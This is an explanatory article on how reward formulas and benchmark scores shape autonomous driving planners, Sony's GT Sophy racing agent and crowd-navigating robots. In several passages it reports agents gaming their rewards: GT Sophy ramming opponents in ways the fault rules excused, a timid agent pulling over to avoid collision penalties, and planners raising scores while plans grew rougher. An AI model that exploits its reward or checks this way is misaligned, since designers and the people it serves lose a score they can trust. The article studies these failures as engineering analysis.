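Almost nothing fails this test. Zhu and colleagues found 410 comfort failures (0.14%) in 291,504 results from a range of planners. Recorded human drivers fail about as rarely, scoring 99.9 out of 100 for comfort in the results published with NAVSIM in 2024. Even on a set of deliberately difficult scenes, the quantity closest to its limit averaged only about a third of that limit, both for people and for the two planners that Zhu and colleagues compared. One of the checks cannot fail because the simplified car has no sideways acceleration.

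NAVSIM's limits come from human driving, and limits set this way can miss discomfort that passengers feel. The strongest push in de Winkel and colleagues' experiment peaked at 2 m/s², below NAVSIM's limits for both braking and speeding up. Participants rated some pushes as more uncomfortable than others, but NAVSIM would give all of them full marks for acceleration.

A stricter test does not necessarily solve the problem. Bench2Drive, a benchmark that runs in the CARLA simulator, checks similar quantities at every moment and reports the share of moments that pass. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared this comfort score with overall driving scores for twenty published systems. The correlation was −0.73, so systems that drove better tended to score lower on comfort. The system with the highest comfort score, 51.51, had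 a driving score of only 30.47 out of 100, while the systems with the highest driving scores scored around 20 for comfort.

A car that barely moves scores well on comfort, as with CaRL's summed reward in CARLA. For this reason, the paper leaves the comfort score out of its main comparison, although its own two systems do relatively well on it.

### What happened when planners trained on the score

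Developers first used benchmark scores to compare finished planners, but now also use them as rewards. A planner first learns by imitating recorded drivers, then by reinforcement learning with the NAVSIM score or something close to it as the reward. Zhu and colleagues tested several published planners before and after this second stage, entirely in simulation.

ReCogDrive shows the pattern most clearly. After reinforcement learning, the score of the smaller of its two versions rose from 0.863 to 0.905, but the average peak acceleration in its plans also rose, from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s². The simulated controller smoothed out most of this increase, so the peak in the car's actual motion rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s², well inside the limit. The planned path also wobbled more than three times as much from side to side, measured by summing changes in the rate of turning.

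To test how much the score responded to wobble, Zhu and colleagues smoothed the plans of another trained planner, DiffusionDrive v2. This removed 70% to 74% of the wobble but changed the average score by less than 0.01. A planner that learns from this score is therefore barely rewarded for planning smoothly.

The roughness also appeared in longer simulated drives, where a planner's choices affect what happens next. After reinforcement learning, Plan-R1, a planner trained on a version of the nuPlan score, had a better overall score, but its average peak jerk along the road rose by 0.14 m/s³ in recorded traffic and by 0.21 m/s³ in traffic that reacts to the car. These increases are small, and nobody asked passengers whether they would notice them. The share of scenes that passed the comfort test hardly changed.

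To measure comfort better, NAVSIM's second version replaces the old term with two, each with a weight of 2 out of a total of 16. The first, history comfort, joins the planned motion to the car's recorded motion just before it. *CodeWAM* (2026) explains that this also tests the transition between the two, where a plan that looks smooth by itself might begin with a jolt. The second, extended comfort, compares plans made from successive observations. If their acceleration, jerk or turning differs too much over the same stretch of time, the planner fails the test. A car whose planner keeps changing its plan could be unpleasant to ride in even if each plan is smooth.

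The new version also passes the planner on any check that the recorded human driver fails in the same scene. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes the aim as reducing false penalties, such as marking down a planner for breaking a limit that the driver broke too. But if the driver exceeds a limit even slightly, the planner can exceed it by any amount in that scene without losing a point.

The extended comfort term showed a problem that the old score had not. The table uses Zhu and colleagues' figures for four planners before and after reinforcement learning. The first score comes from NAVSIM's standard test scenes, and the extended comfort score comes from a harder set. Both run from 0 to 1.

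| Planner | Original score, before → after | Extended comfort, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, smaller | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.764 → 0.329 |
| ReCogDrive, larger | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.769 → 0.204 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.813 → 0.342 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.604 → 0.653 |

Three of the four planners gained points on the original score, but their plans became much less consistent. Under the new score, which accounts for consistency, none of the three showed a reliable overall improvement on the harder scenes. The fourth planner, NoRD, improved on both measures. It chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have helped, but it also started from a much lower score and had more room to improve.

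The planners did not game the comfort term, which was already close to its maximum. Most also became better at staying on the road and making progress, which the score is meant to reward. Zhu and colleagues rescored the DiffusionDrive plans with three comfort formulas that were graded rather than pass-or-fail, and the trained version kept between 65% and 98% of its lead. The loose comfort test therefore doesn't fully explain the higher scores, but those scores did not reflect a loss of smoothness that a passenger might well have cared about.

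The gains also depended on the controller that smoothed the plans. Zhu and colleagues ran 288 scenes, chosen because an earlier planner had failed in them, and let each planner revise its path every half second. With the usual controller, training raised Qwen-Drive's score by 0.136. When the simulated car followed each plan exactly, training lowered the score by 0.388 and increased the number of scenes where the car left the road from 26 to 111. Both sizes of ReCogDrive showed the same reversal. The experiment does not isolate rough plans as the cause, but a developer who checked only the score with the usual controller would have missed the danger.

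None of these results come from a planner trained directly on the second version of the score. That version measures more of the ride, which closes some gaps, but its limits are still pass or fail.

### Learning a driving style

Inverse reinforcement learning is an alternative to setting comfort limits and weights by hand. In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), Markus Kuderer, Shilpa Gulati and Wolfram Burgard proposed using it to fit a self-driving car to its owner. They argued that some passengers like brisk acceleration and others prefer a gentle ride. An owner could drive the car for a while and let it learn their style.

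Kuderer and colleagues' program starts with weights for terms such as acceleration, jerk, speed and distance from other cars. It plans trips and compares them with the owner's. If its trips contain more hard acceleration, it raises the penalty on acceleration and plans again, repeating the process until its trips match the owner's. Using recordings of real drivers, they showed that the method could reproduce noticeably different driving styles.

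Learning the weights from a person's driving works only if people want to be driven the way they drive. Chandrayee Basu and colleagues tested that assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017). Participants drove in a simulator and later rode in it as passengers while it reproduced several driving styles, including their own. They tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also tended to choose the style they believed was their own, although they had actually driven more aggressively.

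The difference may arise because passengers, unlike drivers, don't know when the car is about to brake. They also can't correct a mistake, so they may want a wider safety margin. Whatever the reason, using these participants' driving as a guide to their preferences as passengers would have been a mistake. A program that copied them perfectly would have given many of them a ride they liked less than a gentler one.

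Basu and colleagues also found that preferences varied with the situation. Someone may want a large gap behind a lorry on a motorway but get impatient when the car waits too long at a junction. A single setting from "relaxed" to "sporty" could not capture this variation. The study was small and took place in a simulator, where an aggressive car cannot hurt anyone, so it is better evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size on real roads. But it gives designers a good reason to ask people to judge rides as well as demonstrate them.

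### Waymo's human-rated paths

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, has published a set of such judgements in its *WOD-E2E* dataset (2025). The dataset contains just over 4,000 short recordings of rare and difficult situations. For each one, human raters scored several paths the car could take, on a scale from 0 to 10.

Many earlier benchmarks measure the distance between a planner's path and the recorded driver's path. This treats the driver's choice as the only right answer. Suppose a mattress lies in the road and the recorded driver steers around it to the left. A planner that stops safely in front of it ends up many metres from the recorded path and scores poorly. A planner that follows the driver's path but passes 30 centimetres too close to the mattress scores much better, because its average distance from the recorded path is small.

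Under Waymo's rater feedback score, a planner can score well in more than one way. If raters gave 9 to steering around the mattress and 8 to stopping, a planner that does either gets roughly the matching score. A planner gets a path's full rating if it stays within a certain distance of that path, and the score drops as it moves further away.

Distance therefore still affects the score. A plan that no rater saw is scored by the nearest rated path, so an excellent but unusual solution could score badly. Two plans inside the same margin get the same score even if one is rougher. The raters also judged the driving as a whole from recordings, without riding in the car, and their scores do not separate comfort from safety or good sense. The dataset is a research benchmark that can show whether planners' choices match human judgments, but not what Waymo's own taxis are trained to maximise.

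### Tesla's case for learned values, and the rolling stops

In October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued more broadly that human values are very hard to codify and easier to learn from data. He gave the example of a car that comes to a puddle and can either drive through it or go around it in the oncoming lane. Entering the oncoming lane is usually a bad idea, but here the driver can see far enough ahead to know that nothing is coming, and the puddle is big enough to be worth avoiding. He argued that the right choice is immediately obvious to a person but hard for a programmer to write down.

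A weighted sum handles Elluswamy's puddle poorly because no fixed ratio between the penalty for driving through water and the penalty for entering the oncoming lane suits every situation. The risk of entering the oncoming lane depends on how far the car can see. How bad it is to drive through the puddle depends on its depth, the car's speed and whether someone on the pavement would get soaked. A programmer can add a condition for each of these, and then more for ice, cyclists and roadworks. Elluswamy claims that a system trained on enough human driving learns such trade-offs without anyone listing them.

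This is a company's account of its own approach, and Elluswamy did not publish a comparison between the learned system and a carefully written one on the same puddles. The puddle example has an obvious answer, so it is weak evidence about cases where drivers disagree or where most of them do something they shouldn't.

Tesla had already run into such a case in early 2022, when it recalled 53,822 cars in the United States because its Full Self-Driving Beta software could take them through some junctions without a complete stop. Customers were using the software on public roads, though drivers still had to supervise it. At a junction where every road has a stop sign, a car could roll through at up to 5.6 mph. US law requires a full stop, and Tesla agreed to disable the function after meetings with the federal road safety regulator. The company said it knew of no resulting crashes or injuries.

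Tesla's engineers programmed the rolling stop by hand. The recall filing described a function that worked only on roads with speed limits of 30 mph or less, when the car had detected no moving traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby and visibility was good. Engineers had specified when breaking the rule seemed harmless, and Tesla removed the behaviour by switching the function off in a software update. The recall is therefore no evidence that a learned system went wrong. If anything, it supports Elluswamy's view that writing human judgement into code is difficult.

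But it also exposes a weakness in his alternative. Human drivers often roll through stop signs, so recordings contain many examples of the behaviour the regulator objected to. A system that imitates those drivers would probably learn it too, and engineers would have no single function to switch off. To get full stops, they would have to train on the drivers who make them or write the requirement in by hand.

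## Fair play in Gran Turismo: penalties for unsporting driving

Racing etiquette is harder to write into software than a rule like "come to a full stop", because anyone can check whether a car stopped. Drivers may touch but not ram, and they may defend a position as long as a faster car still has a fair chance to pass. Sony AI's engineers had to express these rules as numbers for GT Sophy, a program that drives in the Gran Turismo racing games, and they chose the reward terms and their weights by hand. After several failures, they had a program that beat some of the world's best players, and Sony later put it in a game.

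GT Sophy, which has driven only simulated cars, began as a laboratory project and raced people in two exhibition events in 2021. Gran Turismo 7 players could first race against it on 21 February 2023, in a limited-time mode, according to Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer*. It became a permanent part of the game that November, with more than 340 cars on nine tracks, according to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026). Version 3.0 followed in December 2025 in a paid add-on.

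### Why a steward's judgement resists a formula

In organised racing, judges called stewards review each incident and decide who, if anyone, to penalise. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) explains why these decisions are hard to encode. A little accidental contact is common and acceptable. The written rules are ambiguous, and stewards consider context, such as what the contact did to the cars in the next few moments, because a tap that does nothing on a straight can spin a car in a corner.

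The game told GT Sophy when it had touched another car, but not who had caused the contact or whether it deserved a penalty.

Other researchers have tried to write the rules out. *Fair Play in the Fast Lane* (2025) builds two sportsmanship rules into a racing planner and says that work on autonomous racing has largely overlooked sportsmanship. *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing* (2025) gives an attacking car the right of way once it is within a set distance behind the defender and at least a set distance to one side. The defender must then leave room on that side, if there was room to begin with, and the attacker must avoid a collision throughout. The paper calls these rules a simplified abstraction. If the defender leaves no room and the cars touch, both have broken a rule, and a steward would still have to decide which one to punish.

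### GT Sophy's reward terms

GT Sophy's reward was a weighted sum of up to eight terms, which the team tuned by hand for each of the three tracks in the 2021 events.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Course progress | Metres gained along the track; nothing while the car is off course |
| Off-course penalty | Time off course, multiplied by speed or by speed squared |
| Wall penalty | Time touching a wall, multiplied by speed squared |
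| Tyre-slip penalty | Tyres sliding in a direction they are not pointing |
| Passing bonus | Metres gained or lost against nearby cars |
| Any-collision penalty | A fixed amount for any contact with another car |
| Rear-end penalty | Contact with a car ahead, multiplied by the difference in velocity squared |
| Unsporting-collision penalty | A further fixed amount for contact that was probably the agent's fault |

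The team added the passing bonus because progress alone did not teach the car to race. A car behind a fast opponent could collect nearly full points by following, without ever risking a pass. With the bonus, a car that goes from 10 metres behind an opponent to 5 metres ahead earns 15 points before weighting, and it loses 15 if the opponent takes the place back. Because the gain and loss are equal, a car cannot earn points by repeatedly dropping back and passing again. The car also loses points whenever an opponent gains on it, which encourages it to defend.

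The any-collision penalty applied to all contact. The rear-end penalty targeted bumping from behind, one of the most common ways to make an opponent lose control and to receive a steward's penalty. It grew with the square of the velocity difference, so hitting a car at a difference of 6 m/s was penalized nine times as heavily as at 2 m/s.

The team used the unsporting-collision penalty only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h and collisions are hard to avoid. Raising the penalty for any collision there had made the agent very timid. The extra penalty applied if the agent hit a car from behind or sideswiped one on a straight. It also applied to any contact in a curve, unless the opponent had hit the agent from behind.

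The next table applies these definitions to five incidents in a curve at Sarthe. The second column gives the driver a steward would probably blame.

| Incident | At fault | Any-collision | Rear-end | Unsporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent brakes too late and hits the car ahead | Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Car ahead brakes a little early and the agent hits it | Agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Opponent hits the agent from behind | Opponent | Yes | No | No |
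| Opponent, slightly ahead, turns across the agent's path | Opponent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent blocks a fair pass without touching anyone | Agent | No | No | No |

Racing rules expect the following driver to allow for early braking, so the penalty in the second incident is fairer than it may look. In the third, the agent is penalized for someone else's mistake, though this penalty is the smallest.

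In the fourth case, the wrong car receives the full penalty. Suppose the agent is on the inside of a curve, its nose level with the other car's door. The other driver turns in as if the inside were empty, and the cars touch at a relative velocity of 4 m/s, mostly sideways. Before weighting, the agent loses 1 point for any collision, 1 for an unsporting collision and 16 for a rear-end collision. The rear-end penalty applies because it requires only that the cars touched and that the other car was further along the track. An agent that met this situation often in training could learn to avoid gaps it was entitled to use.

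None of the reward's eight terms penalises blocking without contact, and the passing bonus rewards the agent for keeping its place. The collision penalty is also too small for a gentle tap that sends an opponent off the track, because it depends on the speeds at impact but not on what happens to the other car afterwards.

### Too cautious, then too aggressive

Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes two simpler approaches the team tried before settling on these penalties.

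The first was to penalise every collision equally. In early tests against drivers from Polyphony Digital, the studio that makes Gran Turismo, the agent sometimes braked near other cars or gave way as they approached, because it lost points even for collisions that other drivers caused. To show the effect clearly, the team trained one agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass and then drove round alone. Like the parked cars in the driving research, it avoided the penalty by giving up the task.

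The second approach was to penalise only collisions the agent caused. The team considered training a program on labelled collisions to predict who was to blame, but had too few examples. Engineers instead wrote rules based on their limited data and conversations with stewards. Under every version of the rules, the agent learned to hit opponents in ways the rules did not count. Wurman and colleagues report that as they tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

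The program was gaming the rules, and making them more detailed did not stop it. A rule that excuses some contacts lets the program make them without penalty, and millions of training steps give it many chances to find them. A steward who saw the same trick twice would start to penalise it, but the formula stayed the same until an engineer noticed the problem and changed it.

The problem became urgent just over a week before the first event, which was held on 2 July 2021. (Peter Wurman, who led the project, told Digital Trends it was two weeks before.) In a test against some of Polyphony's best drivers, GT Sophy's cars pushed opponents out of the way and blocked them aggressively. The testers said organisers would throw such cars out of the event.

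In the time left, the team switched to a small penalty for any contact and larger ones for clear misconduct, trained a new batch of agents and selected the best. Cars that were not at fault still received the small penalty, but it closed the loopholes and was too small to make the agent leave the road. The engineers could then punish obvious offences more heavily without having to decide who was to blame in every case. Sony AI gives two further reasons why penalising all contact no longer made the agent so timid. By then the agent could drive more skilfully near other cars, and it had trained against better opponents.

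### The defeat in July and the win in October

In each event, four copies of GT Sophy raced against four of Japan's top Gran Turismo drivers. In July, GT Sophy won the first two races and led 40 points to 38 before the last. That race, at Sarthe, counted double, and the human team finished first and second to win the event 86 to 70. That day, GT Sophy's cars committed two collision infractions and received one warning, and the human drivers committed one infraction.

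Michael Spranger of Sony AI later told Digital Trends that the agent had lost because it was now too timid. His explanation suggests that the team had overcorrected the penalties in that last week, but the team's own investigation, in Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022), found other causes.

On the final lap, one GT Sophy car passed the human driver Tomoaki Yamanaka, then braked and let him through when he tried to retake the place. Its opponents in training had been too slow to do this, so it had little training in being overtaken. GT Sophy also drove slowly whenever a rival was 40 to 80 metres ahead, too far away to hit. That situation was rare in training, and GT Sophy was relying on an input that showed only whether any car was within 75 metres. Another GT Sophy car spun off because it switched mid-corner from a program for driving alone to one for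 driving in traffic.

A designer who knew only that the agent was too timid might have cut the collision penalties. That could have brought back the ramming without fixing any of the three faults. In the 111 days before the rematch, the team merged the two programs into one, removed the misleading input, added practice at chasing distant cars, trained better opponents and added tests for needless braking. Wurman and colleagues describe the changes to the rewards as small by comparison.

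On 21 October 2021, GT Sophy took first and second place in all three races and won 104 to 52. At Sarthe, however, its cars received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings.

Wurman and colleagues then tested how much the collision penalties mattered by training new agents without some or all of them. They raced these agents at Sarthe against copies of the October version and counted "questionable collisions", a rough guide to how many penalties a steward might give. Agents trained with fewer penalties were notably more aggressive. Test drivers and stewards judged all the altered versions much too unsportsmanlike, including the one that lacked only the any-collision penalty.

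Another experiment kept the reward the same and changed the training opponents. Agents trained only against the game's standard computer drivers caused many collisions and had middling results. Those trained against accident-prone opponents learned to keep away from other cars and were uncompetitive. Training against a mixture of standard drivers and well-behaved trained agents gave the best results on both measures. How fairly an agent drove therefore depended on its training opponents as well as its reward, so too many collisions did not necessarily mean that the penalty was too low.

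### How expert judgement reached the program

Sony's engineers used the opinions of stewards and drivers to revise the reward function's terms and weights and to choose which trained agents would race. They did not fit a reward function to those opinions.

The second route, selecting among trained agents, may have mattered as much as the first. An agent's behaviour keeps shifting during training even after its overall performance levels off, so the team saved thousands of versions. It filtered them by lap time, collisions and time off course, then ran the remaining versions through set tests. A committee reviewed the results and videos to find the versions that seemed most competitive and best behaved. These raced one another, and the finalists raced Polyphony's test drivers, whose impressions counted in the final decision. The reward function therefore only had to produce some agents that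 drove in a sporting way, because people rejected the rest.

Even this did not solve the problems at the start of the Sarthe race, where eight cars accelerate from a standstill into a tight series of bends. The team tried many variations of the reward before the test drivers accepted one. In October the AI cars used a program chosen for the start over the first 2,100 metres, then switched to a more competitive one. One AI car still collided with a human driver in the first bends and dropped to last place, though it recovered to win.

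Few engineering teams have conditions this favourable. A crash in a game hurts nobody, so GT Sophy could safely drive badly until someone noticed. Training an agent to race in traffic took 7 to 12 days on about 20 PlayStations, and the team eventually had access to more than 1,000. Experts could race against the result and say what was wrong with it. A carmaker tuning passenger comfort this way would need many more judges, because passengers differ in what they find comfortable and there are no stewards to rule on it.

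The result also depends on who tunes the weights and in what setting. The team tuned separate weights for each track, and weights found by trial and error can overfit, as in the driving research. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and Devlic, 2022) offers some help with this tuning. In its method, a program predicts each reward term separately, so engineers can measure how strongly each term influences the program's choices. They can then identify which penalty is making a car brake, but a person still has to decide whether the car should brake in that situation.

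The evidence that GT Sophy drives fairly is weaker than the evidence that it drives fast. The evidence for fairness comes from two events with a few stewards' decisions, and from testers who worked with the team. The published results do not compare the three penalties with stewards' rulings on a large set of collisions. Such a comparison would show how often the penalties fall on the wrong car.

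### Sportsmanship after the 2021 races

For the 2023 release, Polyphony wanted GT Sophy to set an example of good driving. In the exhibitions it had sometimes put two tyres on the grass, which the game allows but would be unwise in a real racing car. Wurman told Digital Trends that the team made changes to keep GT Sophy within the lines and again relied on feedback from test drivers. He said that racing against other AI agents could not show whether it was ready for the variety of human driving styles.

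*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a later GT Sophy reward that again tries to assign blame, using "a complex penalty that tries to determine collision fault". The reward also includes a constant penalty for any collision, so the agent is penalized even for contact that the fault rule excuses. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) describes a research version that drives from camera images and uses a fixed penalty for contact and another based on the difference in speed.

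Ma and colleagues also tested whether a language model could take over the designer's job by asking it to write rewards for an agent that would win races, obey the rules and maintain good sportsmanship. For four rounds, the system trained agents on these rewards, chose the best agent and had the model revise the rewards. After each round, a researcher described the chosen agent's faults in one version, and a language model did in another.

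An agent passed if it spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. All 10 final agents passed when a person gave the feedback, compared with 3 of 10 when the language model did. A simpler system that kept the human feedback but wrote only one reward function per round produced 8 passes. The test covered one car on one track, and time in contact is a crude measure of sportsmanship because it doesn't account for who caused the contact. Still, the results suggest that human feedback contributed more than searching through extra reward functions.

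Human judgements of these agents are uncertain. When ten people who knew the game compared pairs of agents, they agreed with each other 78.54% of the time. Expert human judges still evaluate production versions of GT Sophy, and their judgements may vary too.

Sony has begun to experiment with learned weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) fitted the weights for overtaking and collisions, both 0.5 by default, to 118 comparisons between recorded drives. Comparisons that favoured timid driving produced a weight of 0 for overtaking and 2.4 for collisions. Those that favoured aggression produced 2.7 for overtaking and nearly 0 for collisions. The aggressive agents hit more cars than agents trained on the default reward but did not finish significantly higher.

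The researchers ranked the drives by counts such as collisions and attempts to overtake, rather than by stewards' judgments. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons can set how aggressive a driver is, but not that they can teach it which contacts are fair. The experiment also did not change what the collision term measures.

In its five-year retrospective, Sony AI calls sportsmanship the hardest problem of the project. Researcher Alisa Devlic recalls that the team had neither precise rules nor a dataset to learn from. Sony AI says it trained GT Sophy 2.1, released in March 2025, to show greater sportsmanship, and worked with Polyphony to find the right balance of behaviour. In the retrospective, Sony AI discusses learning from human feedback only as part of the field's history, including the 2008 system TAMER, and mentions no released version of GT Sophy with a reward fitted to the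 judgements of stewards or players.

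## Robots moving among people: a fixed comfort distance

GT Sophy lost points for touching other cars, but a delivery robot in a corridor can make bystanders uneasy without touching them. Researchers who train robots to move through crowds therefore usually add a penalty for coming too close. The idea draws on proxemics, the study of how much space people keep between themselves, whose founder, Edward Hall, divided that space into intimate, personal, social and public zones.

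### A penalty for the last 20 centimetres

In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated robot to cross a circle of walking people. The robot's reward at each step depends on d, the smallest gap in metres between it and any person during that step.

| Situation | Reward for the step |
|---|---|
| Collision (d below 0) | −0.25 |
| Gap under 0.2 m | −0.1 + d/2 |
| Robot reaches its goal | 1 |
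| Anything else | 0 |

A robot 10 cm from a person loses 0.05 points per step, and one 20 cm or more away loses nothing. The formula does not include the robot's speed or direction, or whether the person has noticed it. Chen and colleagues took the formula from two earlier systems, and it remained in use. Wang, Wang and Min (2022) trained three rival programs on the same numbers in *Feedback-efficient Active Preference Learning for Socially Aware Robot Navigation*.

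The discount factor of 0.9 penalises delay, although nothing in the table does. At a walking speed of 1 m/s, it takes about 10% off the value of arriving for each second of travel. The published results fit this reading. When the simulated people could react to it, Chen and colleagues' full program took 10.59 seconds on average and scored 0.334, close to the 0.33 predicted by raising 0.9 to the power 10.59.

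The reward does badly on the check from the driving research that compares a crash with staying parked. In one test, Chen and colleagues removed the comfort penalty and had the simulated people ignore the robot. ORCA, a standard collision-avoidance program, hit someone in 57% of runs but still averaged a score of 0.054, higher than the 0 a robot would have scored by never setting off, provided nobody walked into it. The researchers report collisions separately, so readers can see the danger, but a program in training learns only from the score.

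### When a close pass beats a detour

Suppose the robot takes four steps a second and is five seconds from its goal. If it goes straight on, arriving is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59 points. A detour of t seconds reduces that to 0.59 × 0.9ᵗ. Passing close to someone therefore scores higher than the detour when

steps spent close × (0.1 − d/2) < 0.59 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

The robot loses 0.10 points if it spends half a second, or two steps, 10 cm from a person. It goes round if the detour takes one second, which reduces its score by 0.06, but squeezes past if the detour would take two seconds and reduce its score by 0.11. The two choices are equal when the detour takes about 1.8 seconds.

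That figure changes with the distance to the goal. When the robot is fifteen seconds away, arriving is worth only 0.21 points, so each second of delay loses fewer points, and the robot would take a detour of up to 6.3 seconds to avoid the same close pass. The formula therefore makes the robot go further out of its way to avoid people early in a trip than near the end, for no reason that a bystander would recognise.

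Changing the weight affects the route differently from changing the distance. Suppose someone is standing in a waiting room, again five seconds from the robot's goal. The robot can squeeze past with a 10 cm gap and no delay, go round the person's other side with a 25 cm gap and a two-second delay, or go round a row of chairs with a 50 cm gap and a three-second delay. Each pass lasts half a second.

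| Formula | 10 cm gap | 25 cm gap | 50 cm gap | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 10 cm |
| Weight doubled | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 25 cm |
| Distance doubled to 0.4 m | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 50 cm |

Doubling the weight makes the robot avoid the tightest pass, but a 25 cm gap still carries no penalty, so even a weight a hundred times larger would not send this robot round the chairs. Doubling the comfort distance penalises the 25 cm gap as well, and the robot takes the longest route. A designer who hears that people find the robot too close therefore has to know whether they object to gaps that the formula already penalises or to gaps that it does not.

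Chen and colleagues' results show a similar tradeoff. When simulated people could react to the robot, a version of ORCA with an extra safety margin never came within 20 cm of anyone, but it took 12.29 seconds to arrive and scored 0.284. Their full program spent 3% of its time within 20 cm of someone, arrived 1.7 seconds sooner and scored 0.334. Because the people were simulated, the results can't show whether real people would accept a robot coming closer so that it could arrive sooner.

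Researchers also disagree about where discomfort starts. Wang and colleagues trained their rival programs with the 20 cm limit but measured discomfort at 30 cm. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a 45 cm limit, measures comfort only on trips where the robot reaches its goal, and reports collisions and timeouts separately. This keeps failed trips from distorting the comfort figures, but a robot that gets stuck in every dense crowd could still get an excellent comfort score from the easy trips.

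### Freezing, detours and cutting in

The best-known explanation for why robots stop dead in crowds is a failure in planning, unrelated to rewards, although it may look like the result of too large a comfort penalty. Trautman and Krause (2010) described this failure in *Unfreezing the robot*. Planning software predicts where people will go and picks a path between them, and many planners predicted each person's movements separately. In a dense crowd, as Chen and colleagues explain, the places where people might be a few steps later can cover the entire space. The planner then classifies every way forward as unsafe and the robot freezes, although people would probably have made room for it. Changing the weight on comfort would not help. Trautman and Krause's remedy was to predict the movements of the robot and the people together, assuming they would cooperate.

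A reward can in principle also make a robot stand still. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, reaching a goal ten seconds away is worth 0.35 points, and spending two seconds 10 cm from a person loses about 0.4. If every route involved that much closeness, the robot would score higher by staying put. This is a calculation, not an observed failure. Chen and colleagues do show one program slowing dramatically for four seconds and another passing people aggressively, but both were trained without the comfort penalty. The two programs differed in how they combined information about several people at once.

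Enlarging the distance can easily produce wide detours, as in the waiting room, but a slower trip does not always give people more space. In Wang and colleagues' simulations with ten pedestrians, CADRL, an older program trained on the written reward, took 34.7 seconds and spent a quarter of its time within 30 cm of someone. Their own program took 30.1 seconds and spent 2.5% of its time that close. People also don't always object to detours. In a trial with a real robot, one participant praised it for going round the crowd from the start.

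The penalty depends on the size of the gap, regardless of who creates it. If a robot crosses in front of a walker and forces them to stop short, it receives no penalty as long as the gap never falls below 20 cm. Wang and colleagues warn that a robot trained among responsive people can learn to make everyone yield, though they do not measure how often this happens. To prevent it, they followed Chen and colleagues in making the robot invisible to the simulated pedestrians during training. A robot that cuts in front of people who cannot see it will often hit them, so it learns not to. This changes the training environment, but the penalty formula still ignores who made room. It also teaches the robot that nobody will make room for it, which is close to the assumption that makes planners freeze.

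People make room for robots on real pavements. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) studied delivery robots in public use and drew attention to how people on the street worked to accommodate them. A robot judged only by logged distances would get credit for that work.

Wang and colleagues also report that robots trained on written rewards learn to game them with unnatural movements, such as repeatedly turning 180 degrees to avoid collisions or penalties for closeness. They don't say how often this happened. In their trial with a real robot, participants complained that a program trained on the written reward kept stopping suddenly, which made one of them "a little nervous and annoyed". To protect the hardware, the researchers had set the robot to stop whenever it tried to turn more than 90 degrees. Some of the stops may have been sharp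 turns that this rule blocked, so the complaint may reflect the rule as well as the reward.

### One delivery robot on two hospital wards

Even with a better distance, designers would still have to decide whose comfort it should suit. In 2008, Bilge Mutlu and Jodi Forlizzi published an ethnographic study of TUG, a commercial robot that carried drugs between hospital wards. TUG found its own way through corridors and lifts and announced its arrival. The researchers examined it as part of the staff's ordinary working life.

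Staff on different hospital wards had opposite opinions of the same robot, TUG. According to Bakadesuyo's *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog account of the research, one worker on the post-natal ward called it "a delight" and another called it "my buddy". Staff on the cancer ward found it extremely annoying. One difficulty was that the robot could not tell whether it had come at a good time. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, Boinot links the warmer reception to work that was easier to program and concludes that designers should fit a robot to the culture of each unit. The manufacturer, Aethon, was using the findings to improve the robot, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Mutlu's work on robots in NewScientist*.

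The study did not test a comfort distance, but it shows a limit of any formula that measures only movement. Suppose TUG drives down both wards at the same speed and keeps the same distance from everyone. The formula must give both trips the same score, whatever its weights, even though staff on one ward welcome the robot and staff on the other resent it. Keeping more distance would not make up for arriving at a bad moment, but a designer could set separate weights for each ward or add a term for how busy the staff are.

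Acceptable behavior also depends on the robot's task. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, point out that a robot must enter someone's personal space to hand over an object. They also argue that passing bystanders quickly is more acceptable when a robot is carrying urgent medical equipment than when it is returning to recharge.

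### Learning from how pedestrians walk

People make these adjustments without a formula, so one alternative is to infer one from their behaviour. Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues did this with recordings of pedestrians in *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their model predicts the movements of everyone in an encounter together, as Trautman and Krause had proposed. It covers both whether people pass on the left or right and the natural variation in how they walk once they have chosen.

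The designer first lists features of a path, such as its distances from other people and its accelerations. Each feature gets a weight θ, and the model assigns a set of paths x the probability

p(x) = exp(−θ·f(x)) / Z

where f(x) holds the features of those paths and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Paths with a total cost one unit lower are about 2.7 times as likely. The program adjusts the weights until the average features of its predicted paths match those of the recorded ones, much as Kuderer and colleagues' program did for driving styles.

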